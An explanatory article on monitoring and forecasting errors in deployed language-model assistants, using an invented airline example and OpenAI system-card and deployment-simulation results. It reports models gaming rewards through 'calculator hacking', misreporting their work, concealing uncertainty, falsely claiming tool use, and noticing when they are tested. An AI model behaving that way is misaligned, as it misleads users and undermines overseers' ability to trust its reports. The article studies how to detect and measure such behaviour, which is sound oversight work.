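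Even when a group of responses shares an error, the explanation given for it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test that removed the images from questions about charts and recorded how often the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. This looked like a much greater willingness to make things up, but strict format rules explain a large part of the increase. Some prompts had instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no room to say that the image was missing. With looser rules, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, while GPT-5.1's was almost unchanged at 34.1%.

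The same document reports that on coding tasks designed to be impossible, GPT-5.2 had a deception rate of 25.6%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1. In some of these tasks, the instructions didn't match the code provided, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, since the model really tried to do the task and did not falsely claim success. A team that had named the group "false claims of success" from its summary alone would have mislabeled these cases. People therefore need to read the conversations themselves and be free to reject the group.

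### Patterns confirmed on the data that suggested them

A group that stands out for its size may be large only by chance. Suppose the invented airline has 40 candidate patterns, each of which affects a steady 0.2% of conversations. A sample of 1,000 should contain about two cases of each. Any particular pattern has only a 1.7% chance of appearing six times or more, but there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the 40 will. If one appears six times and the team counts it again in the same sample, it will find the same six cases and conclude that the error has tripled. A new sample would probably contain about two.

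This may partly explain why the staff claims affected 0.24% of the conversations in which the airline discovered them but only 0.15% of the new ones. The team noticed these claims partly because the first sample happened to contain a lot of them.

The wording of the definition can also fit the old cases too closely. For example, all 12 confirmed replies might contain the word "team". A rule that flags "team" would find all of them, but on new conversations it would miss "I asked a colleague" and wrongly flag "our team will email you". The judge's accuracy on the new category therefore has to be measured on new conversations too. Even a judge with 99.5% specificity would wrongly flag about 50 of 10,000 conversations, compared with 15 real cases. People can read all the flagged conversations, since there are so few.

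One way to get new data is to set aside a random half of the sample before anyone reads it. The team can use that half to check whether a pattern found in the other half was real that week. They can use the following week's conversations to check whether the pattern is still happening, but if it has disappeared by then, they can't tell a brief fault from a false alarm using those conversations alone, so it is worth having both.

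Williams and colleagues separate the search for new behaviours from the decision to accept them. Their audit produces candidates, and they use an independent step to check whether each one is new or fits an existing category, under rules fixed in advance. For each accepted type, they write instructions for a grading model and count the cases in the same sample. Reusing the sample could inflate the count, but this was the safer error because they were testing a claim that no new behaviour was common, and a higher count would make that claim harder to support. They also freeze the grader's instructions before a model's release and run the grader again on real traffic afterwards, which provides a count on new data.

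### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

OpenAI has described one new behaviour in enough detail to test such an audit. GPT-5.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. For example, a user might ask for 18% of 2,450, and the model would enter the calculation in the browser, get 441, and present the answer as something it had looked up. OpenAI reported this behaviour in December 2025 and named it "calculator hacking".

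OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn training rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. According to Sheahan and Carroll, GPT-5.1 learned to invoke search superficially. Training most likely rewarded the model for using the browser without distinguishing a real search from a calculation. By March 2026, OpenAI was tracking the behaviour as a category of deception, which the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model also benefited by avoiding citations, since a calculation would leave it with no web page to cite.

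OpenAI reports that calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. According to the GPT-5.2 system card, monitors that read the models' reasoning found deception of all kinds in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's production traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. The card doesn't break these figures down by type, but if calculator hacking had become rare by GPT-5.2, that could account for much of the fall.

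Williams and colleagues later gave separate rates for calculator hacking and seven other kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts and lying about tools. If no reply falls into two categories, calculator hacking made up roughly 1% of cases across the eight categories in GPT-5.2 and 3% in GPT-5.4. Although the behaviour had already been named and tracked, its rate rose from 11 to 35.2 per 100,000 replies between the two models, an increase that OpenAI's forecast did not predict.

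### Would an audit have caught it before release?

Williams and colleagues say that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. When they ran it on a deployment simulation of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, even though the older conversations they replayed did not have to contain any examples. This is encouraging because the audit was not limited to known faults.

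However, the test was retrospective, and OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, so the researchers knew what a successful audit should find. Calculator hacking was also a single, relatively common behaviour, and they describe the result as "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity. A stronger test would plant several unfamiliar faults in the replies at different frequencies and have people who didn't know about them run the audit.

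When Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 answer about 100,000 WildChat prompts, calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate to the one in deployment. Ordinary conversations from 2023 and 2024 were therefore enough to provoke a fault that first appeared in a model from late 2025. But in that part of the study, the grader had a list of categories that already included calculator hacking. An auditor outside OpenAI could have obtained examples, but might not have recognised them as a new pattern.

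For GPT-5.4, the audit of production conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. But the detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 assumes that the audit can catch a new type after ten appearances. If it needed 50, the threshold would be about 10 in 100,000. One success with a common behaviour is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Hallucination or deception?

OpenAI measures deception and hallucination separately. It defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning, and it measures hallucination with the web-searching grader described earlier. Calculator hacking counts as deception under this definition, but the hallucination grader could easily miss it because the answer, that 18% of 2,450 is 441, is correct.

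The invented airline's definition of hallucination includes false accounts of what the model did. If the model says "I looked this up" when it only did a calculation, that is therefore a hallucination as well as a deception. If the model leaves the user with the impression that it searched but never says so, there is no false statement to count. A hallucination monitor might reasonably ignore that case, although it would still interest anyone studying the model's honesty.

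OpenAI's definition of deception, unlike the everyday one, doesn't require an intention to mislead. OpenAI's terms also overlap. In its system card, OpenAI discusses the missing-image test under deception and writes that GPT-5.2 was more willing to "hallucinate answers". For some categories, OpenAI does rely on the model's reasoning as evidence. For instance, it counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not.

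An operator that rents a model usually can't see this reasoning, so it may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake, but it can still compare the statement with the tool log. In the WildChat study, hiding the reasoning from the judge but not the tool calls and replies made predictions of production rates only slightly worse on average, with the typical error rising from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Predictions of how often a model conceals its uncertainty worsened much more. Why the assistant falsely claimed to have asked the baggage team makes little difference to the airline's customers, but it may matter a good deal to the engineers, because a flawed reward in training and a confusing prompt need different fixes.

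### Pooling signals from tasks that share an ability

Some new errors are spread too thinly to stand out in any one product. Hospitals have this problem because they use the same language model for many tasks. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals organise monitoring around the model's abilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting data, and pool the results from all the tasks that depend on each ability. They call this capability-based monitoring.

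A hypothetical hospital uses a model to summarise a patient's stay, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in all three, but too rarely in any one task to cause concern. After combining staff reports from all three tasks, the hospital finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three.

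The statistical argument is sound if the tasks share a fault. Suppose the invented airline also uses a model to summarise phone calls, emails and complaints for its staff. It checks 500 summaries of each kind a week and usually finds false statements in about 10 of each. One week, it finds them in 15 of each. Chance alone would produce 15 or more for a given kind about one week in 12, so none of the three results is remarkable by itself. But the total is 45 instead of the usual 30, and chance would produce a total that high less than one week in 150.

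Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one task, so the airline should keep a count for each task as well as the pooled count. Kellogg and colleagues likewise expect the riskiest medical uses to need their own monitoring.

They support pooling with an argument and this imagined case, but they did not test whether it finds more faults, or finds them sooner, in a real hospital. They acknowledge that nobody has yet settled on a full list of abilities or on the error levels that should trigger an alarm. A pooled count shows only that something has changed, so somebody still has to read the conversations to notice that the inputs were long.

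Kellogg and colleagues add that developers who find a weakness in one model should check related models, since many of them learn from similar data. An airline that finds false staff claims in its chat assistant should look for them in its email assistant too, even if the two models come from different companies.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A team that keeps finding new kinds of error needs some way to decide when it has looked enough. There is a simple estimate, known as Good-Turing after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

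chance that the next conversation contains an unseen kind of error ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ conversations examined

Suppose the invented airline's reviewers sort the confirmed errors from 5,000 conversations into kinds, and nine kinds have appeared only once. The estimated share of conversations with a kind of error not yet seen is then 9 ÷ 5,000, or 0.18%, so about 180 customers a week may be encountering errors that nobody on the team has seen. The estimate uses the kinds that appeared only once because, when there are many of them, the sample has probably missed many others.

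The estimate is for a sample whose size the team chose in advance. If the team recalculates it every day and stops as soon as the figure looks low enough, it will tend to stop on a lucky day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with betting scores like those described earlier. To test whether the chance of an unseen kind is still at least u, the score changes after each output as follows:

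- no new kind of failure: multiply by 1 + λu
- a new kind of failure: multiply by 1 + λ(u − 1)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the chance really is u or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so a score of 20 is strong evidence that the chance has fallen below u. With u at 0.1% and λ at 1, a new score would reach 20 after about 3,000 conversations without a new kind of error. But a single new kind would multiply the score by 0.001, and recovering would take about 6,900 more conversations. The team also can't know when the chance drops below 0.1%. Li and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets of every size that start at different times. This makes the method more robust but lengthens the wait.

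In a test on records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave a lower upper limit than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated looks. It was lower even than an uncorrected Good-Turing limit, which is valid for only a single look.

The result depends on what counts as new. Li and colleagues suggest several options, such as a fixed list of categories or a measure of how similar two failures are. Another is to call a failure new if no existing fix would address it. That definition suits the airline well because it would usually group a false claim to have asked the baggage team with a false claim to have asked the refunds team, since the same fix would address both.

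Their guarantee applies to testing before release, with tasks drawn from a fixed mix. There, the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure can only fall as the team examines more outputs. In production, a new policy page or model version can suddenly raise it again, so the airline would have to start a new score after every such change. The method also counts only the failures that someone recognises. If the judge and the reviewers both wrongly accept that the assistant can phone the baggage team, they will never count its false claims to have done so.

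## Tracing the cause and testing the fix on real conversations

The invented airline now knows that its assistant falsely claims to have consulted staff in about 0.15% of conversations. The team has ruled out a change in the judge, but it doesn't know why the assistant makes the claim. To find out, the engineers can replay stored conversations. This is quicker than guessing at a cause, editing the live prompt and waiting to see whether the claims stop, and it is safer because no customer sees the results.

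### Changing one part at a time

An answer depends on the documents, the retrieval step that selects passages from them, the prompt, the model and the tools. Suppose that in the week the false claims began, the airline updated its document index, added an instruction to the prompt to "sound like one of our team", and moved to a new version of the model. Timing alone can't show which of these changes caused the false claims.

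The team collects 60 conversations with a confirmed false claim, cuts each one off just before the claim, and has the assistant write the next reply five times. It then repeats this with only one part changed. These results are also invented.

| Part | What the team changes | False staff claims in 300 replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 120 |
| Documents | Restores the earlier index | 117 |
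| Retrieval | Has a person pick the passages | 123 |
| Prompt | Restores the earlier wording | 6 |
| Model | Restores the earlier version | 9 |
| Tools | Makes every tool call succeed | 118 |

The replay with nothing changed is essential because the assistant's answers vary. All 60 original replies contained a false claim, but the assistant repeats the claim in only 40% of replays. Without this control, a team that tried a useless edit would see false claims in 120 of 300 replies and conclude that the edit had prevented 60% of the false claims.

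Restoring either the earlier prompt or the earlier model almost eliminates the claims, so the problem comes from combining the new prompt with the new model. The airline can fix it by changing either one, but editing a sentence in the prompt is easier than giving up the new model.

Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. If an out-of-date baggage allowance appears on two policy pages, the model can still repeat it after either page is removed, and the team may wrongly conclude that the documents did not cause the error. When no single change helps, the team should restore the last complete setup that worked and then add the new parts back one at a time.

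When an answer contradicts a policy page, the stored record can help the team find the cause faster. The team checks whether the index contained the page, whether the search retrieved it, and whether its text reached the model. In the earlier refund example, the assistant had the right page but misread it, so a better search would not have helped.

### Failure classes and causes

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts production failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Most of the causes an airline could fix itself fall under integration, which covers the connections between the model and the rest of the software. They include a stale document index, invented tool calls, and text that the software cuts when a conversation grows too long. Bajaj suggests flagging conversations that fill more than 85% of the model's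 context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An unannounced update by the model's supplier counts as model drift, and test questions that don't resemble live ones count as an evaluation failure.

But the classes mix causes with consequences. Bajaj puts invented legal citations under safety and compliance because of the harm they do, although they arise from ordinary hallucination. Bajaj also attributes Air Canada's misleading answer to the lack of any check against a live policy database. The missing check explains why nobody stopped the answer, but not why the chatbot gave it. A team that wants to prevent repeats should record the cause and the missing check separately.

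Of the 36 public incidents in Bajaj's collection, 19 set off no alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The collection includes only incidents serious enough to reach courts, regulators, researchers or the press, so it can't show how common each cause is in everyday use.

### Who has to be told

The people who maintain the faulty part need the definition and a few examples. The airline's support staff should also know, since customers may call about a conversation with the baggage team that never happened. If the assistant has promised refunds that don't exist, the airline should search its stored conversations for the affected customers and contact them before they rely on the promise.

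European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about baggage and refunds is not in any of the listed areas, but since 2 August 2026 the airline has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

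Providers of high-risk systems must base their monitoring on a written plan. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on these plans, including a template. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to follow the template.

The start date for incident reports is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. Legal 500 describes a postponement, but it covers parts of Chapter III, and the monitoring and reporting duties are in Chapter IX. A company whose system may be high-risk should take legal advice before assuming it can wait until December 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would make a wrong medical analysis by an AI system reportable even if the harm came only after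 a clinician acted on it.

### How deployment simulation works

The 60 replayed conversations can show what causes a known error, but not how a new prompt or model will affect everyone else. For that, the team needs to replay a random sample. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
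2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Write and freeze grading instructions for every known kind, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

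The simulation covers one reply, so it doesn't show how a customer would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model, so the candidate model may repeat a false statement that it would not have made itself.

Models rarely classify the simulated conversations as tests, which is an advantage over handwritten tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of traditional tests.

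### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned false or misleading statements by the model. The researchers registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved their software and replaced the forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

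Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%).

Three of the usual test's six misses were about extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test predicted no change. In the 10 cases that weren't about extremism, the simulation was right 9 times and the usual test 7 times, but 10 cases are too few to show how much better the simulation is. None of the 13 cases were about hallucination, because the usual test covers only harmful content. Across all the categories, including those about false statements, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

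Forecasting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI reports that its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows the categories closest to hallucination, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
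| Misreported work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claims of work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for false claims about tools was within 5% of the actual rate, even though that rate had more than tripled. But its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In five of these seven categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate.

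Over all 20 categories, the simulation also failed to beat that assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the observed share q of replies in the category:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). This measure gives the most weight to large errors in common categories. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its success on tool claims, and calculator hacking then made its average the worse one. The simulation did better in an earlier version of the analysis, partly because somebody had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

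The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories partly reflects how they were chosen, since assuming no change is bound to do badly where changes are large. An operator also can't know in advance which categories will change. The results support using simulation to warn of large changes, but they don't justify treating a specific forecast, such as 127, as a measurement.

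### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from live ones, or because users send the new model different messages. The researchers separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations) × (that replay rate ÷ forecast)

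The first ratio measures how realistic the simulation is, since the model and the source of the conversations are both the same. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's older conversations. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, they can partly cancel out.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from unrealistic conditions. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem, since corrected, was that they generated replies with different software from the live service. This is encouraging because an operator can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

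Users' messages still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers therefore suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

The invented airline can check its own simulation in the same way. Suppose 4.0% of its live replies contain a hallucination, but when the current assistant replays the same conversations the figure is 3.2%, perhaps because the simulated tools never fail. A candidate model scores 2.4%. Comparing that with the live rate would suggest a 40% improvement, while comparing the two replays suggests 25%. A better forecast is:

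live rate × candidate's replay rate ÷ current assistant's replay rate = 4.0% × 2.4 ÷ 3.2 = 3.0%

This assumes that the simulation understates both rates by the same proportion, which may not be true if the candidate uses tools more often than the current assistant.

### Simulating tools

When a team replays conversations from an assistant that can cancel bookings, a candidate model with access to the live booking system might cancel a real passenger's flight. Without any tools, though, the model can't do the work, so the team can't check whether it describes that work accurately.

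Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees, where one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The simulating model had the original tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared real and simulated versions of the same work and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

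The researchers had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds of testing against the same judge, which they also strengthened, so the 49.5% is a result for a simulator tuned to fool that judge. A convincing tool result can also be wrong. If the simulator tells the airline's assistant that a cancellation succeeded when the real system would have returned an error, "I have cancelled your booking" will look true in the replay even though it would have been false in the real conversation. The airline could avoid much of this problem by running its few booking tools on a copy of the database from the time of each conversation.

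### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested the public WildChat collection. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of its conversations. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

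This is useful for an outsider comparing models from several companies, although the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT, which also supplied WildChat's conversations. WildChat would be much less useful to the airline, because very few of its conversations are likely to involve an airline's policy pages or a booking system. The airline should replay its own conversations instead.

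### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) applies the method to its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the two replays to reduce the effect of unrealistic conditions. It forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misreported work from GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no calculator hacking, and its audit found no new kind of misbehaviour.

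OpenAI counted a difference as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing several categories. The earlier study had nine categories. If they were independent, that rule would produce at least one false finding 61% of the time even if the models behaved identically. The 30% fall is therefore more convincing than the 10% one, though neither was measured on live traffic.

The replays also showed more fabricated facts, but OpenAI did not list this increase among the significant changes. It considers the increase low-risk because the overall rate is very low and the judge for this category has lower precision. However, fabricated facts had been the most common of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's live traffic, at about one reply in 310.

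Low precision is also a weak reason to dismiss an increase in flags. Suppose a judge flags 300 replies per 100,000, and only 100 of them contain a fabricated fact. If fabrications rise to 150 and false alarms stay at 200, the judge will flag 350, so a 50% rise in fabrications produces only a 17% rise in flags. A new model's style might also cause more false alarms, which would raise the number of flags even if fabrications did not increase. People can tell which has happened by reading a random sample of the flagged replies from each model.

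OpenAI has had trouble keeping up the last step, checking forecasts after release. Its simulation software changed so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly compare that card's forecasts with live rates. A smaller operator could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old software and grader until it has checked the forecast.

### Later results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, reports deployment simulation only for coding work inside the company, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT came true. In 54,218 replayed tasks, a monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's replays and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was flagged less often for deception and concealed uncertainty, among other categories. These are a monitor's flags on employees' coding tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT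 misinforms the public.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs of awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If newer models increasingly recognise replays, deployment simulation will lose one of its main advantages.

Two tests designed to provoke false reports gave larger differences. On selected coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour. The results are good evidence that Astra is more honest about failed work under those conditions, but they don't measure how often either model misreports its work in ordinary use.

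### Test sets made from errors that users flagged

In both cards, OpenAI measures hallucination mainly on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. OpenAI then found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when Astra had little time to reason. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors.

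Such a set is good for checking whether a known error is fixed, but it can make a new model look better than an old one when they are equally good. In the invented example below, each model answers the same 100,000 questions and makes 4,000 errors on average.

| Questions | Number | Old model's chance of error | New model's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models have the fact wrong | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
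| Only the old model has it wrong | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Only the new model has it wrong | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| Both models sometimes slip | 20,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Both models always get it right | 77,000 | 0% | 0% |

The team builds a test from the old model's 4,000 errors. It contains 1,000 questions that both models get wrong, 1,000 that only the old model gets wrong, and 2,000 that the old model got wrong by chance. It omits the 1,000 questions that only the new model gets wrong, because the old model answered those correctly and users had no errors to flag.

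| Answers | Errors on the 4,000 questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's original answers | 4,000 | 100% |
| Old model, run again | 2,200 | 55% |
| New model | 1,200 | 30% |

The new model appears to make 70% fewer errors when compared with the old model's original answers. Running the old model again removes the effect of bad luck, since it makes random slips on only 200 of the 2,000 questions the second time, but the new model still appears to make 45% fewer errors. Neither rerunning the old model nor adding more questions of the same kind can correct this remaining difference, which arises because the questions include the old model's false beliefs and leave out the new model's.

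The size of this bias in OpenAI's results is unknown, because OpenAI says that the flagged conversations came from its prior models but doesn't say which. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be nearly fair if all the conversations came from models older than GPT-5.5, but it favours GPT-5.6 Sol if many came from GPT-5.5 itself. This bias would tend to produce a slightly lower error rate and far fewer repeats of the flagged error, since the selection affects the flagged error more than any others in the reply. A real improvement could produce the same result.

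OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it expects older models to do worse on a set of prompts that attackers designed to defeat them. In the hallucination section, it warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use but does not mention that the comparison may favour newer models. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, with the internal hallucination benchmark as an example.

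A fairer test would include equal numbers of errors from both models. In the invented example, the old model would lead by the same margin on a set built from the new model's errors, so the two biases would cancel out. Before release, nobody has flagged the new model's errors, so the team has to find them by replaying a random sample of conversations with both models.

### Testing the airline's fix

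The hypothetical airline removes the instruction to "sound like one of our team" and tells the assistant not to say that it has contacted staff. In replays of the 60 affected conversations, the assistant then makes 4 false claims in 300 replies, down from 120. The edit works on the conversations where the problem occurred, but any new errors are likely to appear in other conversations.

The team therefore replays 5,000 random recent conversations with both prompts, and people check the replies that the judge flags. They confirm a hallucination in 110 replies with the old prompt and 125 with the new one. The hallucination appears in both replies in 80 conversations, only in the old prompt's reply in 30, and only in the new prompt's reply in 45.

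If the prompts were equally good, the 75 conversations in which only one reply is wrong would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 45 about one time in ten, so the count alone is inconclusive. But when people read the 45 new errors, they find 18 in which the assistant denies that any staff member has seen the customer's request, although a human agent replied earlier in the same chat. The assistant has applied the new instruction too broadly, so the team changes it to "say that staff have been involved only if the conversation or log shows it" and repeats both replays.

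The airline then gives the revised prompt to a random half of its customers for a week. Both halves ask about the same mix of topics, so a strike or a holiday can't explain a difference between them. In 10,000 conversations from each half, the team would expect about 15 false staff claims with the old prompt and hardly any with the new one. It also compares the new prompt's overall hallucination rate with the forecast from the replay, to learn how far it can trust the next forecast. If an error costs customers money, such as a false promise of a refund, the airline should give everyone the fix at once and compare the results with the week before, even though that comparison is less reliable.
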